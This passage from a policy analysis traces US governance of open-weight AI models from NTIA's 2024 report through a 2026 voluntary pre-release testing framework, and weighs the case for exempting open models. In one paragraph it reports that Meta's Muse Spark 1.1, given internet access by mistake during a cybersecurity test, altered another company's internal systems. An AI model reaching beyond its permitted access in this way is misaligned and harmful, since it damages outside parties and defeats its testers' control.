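NTIA presented the grid as an example, not as proposed policy. The grid never lists restricting the model as a response when only people with doctorates can use it to make a weapon, because controls on materials cover the few people involved. Restricting models is the only response left when an average person could use one to make a weapon and the materials are already tightly regulated.

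### Objections to the recommendation

Some supporters of open models thought the government should rule out restrictions. Databricks, a software company that publishes models, told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks, even for the most advanced ones. Developers who agree have good reason to dislike NTIA keeping the option to restrict models later. A company could spend tens of millions of dollars on a model it plans to publish, then find that officials have decided a threshold for restrictions has been crossed.

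People who favour limits can object that NTIA put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because further testing only delays a model's release, while publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone. This is a good argument for testing before release, which NTIA supported for some models. It is a weaker argument for banning models like Llama 2, because almost any useful technology might turn out to be dangerous, and by July 2024 people had been using Llama 2 for a year with little evidence of serious harm.

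A more practical objection is that NTIA set no thresholds itself, leaving them to other agencies. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. The recommendation was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it would protect against later ones only if the government developed that capacity.

### What the revocation changed

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. This removed the official definition of a dual-use foundation model and the basis for requiring companies to report on the largest models. There were no restrictions on open weights to lift. NTIA's report did not need to be repealed because it was only advice to Biden, who had left office.

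Three days later Trump signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan within 180 days.

In the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued a rule that placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule too.

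### The July 2025 action plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI says that start-ups can use such models without depending on a single supplier, that businesses and governments can run them without sending sensitive data to another company, and that academics need them for research. It also says that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards, and that the United States should have leading ones founded on American values. Zuckerberg and LeCun had made much the same argument to senators in September 2023.

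The plan leaves the decision to publish a model to its developer and makes the government responsible for creating a supportive environment. It recommends better access to computing power for researchers and start-ups. It also gives NTIA the new task of bringing companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

This is the active version of the third option in NTIA's report, which was to accept or promote openness. The plan kept some monitoring by telling the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks. But it dropped the link between evidence and action, since it neither set a threshold at which the government would consider restricting open weights nor asked anyone to develop one.

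### The 2026 testing framework

By mid-2026 the administration was more worried about AI, mainly because of cyberattacks. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It ordered a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

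The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Those partners would get early access so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, could strengthen their defences. The order states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

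The framework that officials wrote after the order excludes open models, which the order itself does not mention. The White House has not published the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August, citing people familiar with the matter, that it defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework also reportedly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The definition exempts open models from testing, since the provision on released models would still have allowed tests before release.

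Accounts differ slightly on the exemption's scope. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that it covered open models made by American companies, while Axios described it as covering open models in general. Meta's open models are exempt under both accounts. Ramkumar's sources said Meta might not have to submit its closed models either, because the framework was aimed at the most powerful systems, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

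The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies at a meeting on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, an article for The Daily Signal. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but smaller developers could not read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published.

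The framework is voluntary, but a company might find it hard to refuse. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, the exemption gives Meta and other open developers a commercial advantage, because they can release a model without waiting for the government.

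### The case for the exemption

A voluntary system works only if developers want good relations with the government. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. If officials reviewed only American open models, they would miss the strongest open models and might push some users towards Chinese alternatives.

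The review also relies on keeping a model secret. Axios reported that, during the 30 days, a company would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs. A developer of open-weight models could do all of this, but would then publish the weights.

In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that open-weight models lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Some opponents of reviews also argue that checking an open model's safeguards is of little use when users can remove them.

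### The case against the exemption

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) accepts that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but does not think this justifies exempting them from safety reviews. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign achieved more than it should have.

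MacCarthy's best example comes from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by the outside company running it gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, weeks after making the model available to the public. At the time, it was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that a plan to publish a model is no reason to test it less.

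That is persuasive, because a model's abilities before release do not depend on what its developer plans to do with the weights. A plan to release them is, if anything, a reason to test more. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The government could not have done the same with a model people had already downloaded.

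MacCarthy's answer on safeguards is less convincing. He says people can also remove the safety features of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, so the risk of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. But the developer of a closed model can screen the data that customers use for fine-tuning. A better answer is to test an open model with its safeguards removed. Biden's order had taken the same approach in its definition. Software companies could also learn from such a test which flaws the model could find, and would have some time to fix them before the model was released.

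MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, and thinks it could enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. This would probably keep most businesses from using a banned model, but it would do less to stop a criminal who already had a copy and a suitable computer. He accepts that foreign companies and data centres are the harder problem, and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

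The case for testing the most capable American open models is therefore stronger than for banning them. Testing before release gives officials and software companies information they cannot get in time any other way. Testing American models would tell them little about Chinese ones, but the government could test those without anyone's permission once they are public.

### Meta's release policy and the position in December 2026

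Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, described the release as a reversal because Meta had kept its recent models closed. The model appears to be the open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as the largest Llama 2 model, though it uses only 42 billion at a time. Meta built it for programming and for long tasks with little supervision. It runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a user who has downloaded the weights may not need a data centre even for a very large model. This weakens any plan to control open models through cloud companies.

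Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the risks specific to open weights. It also tested the model for the most severe risks under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta wrote those thresholds and judged the results itself. The licence, like Llama 2's, lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

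Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. Meta now seems to decide model by model and to hold back at least some of its strongest work. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's statement to senators in 2023 that Meta did not release everything, although it was publishing its best language models at the time.

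The White House finalised its framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner found that it was still unreleased in mid-October. No federal law requires Meta to have an open model tested or approved before publication, but Dille reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models.
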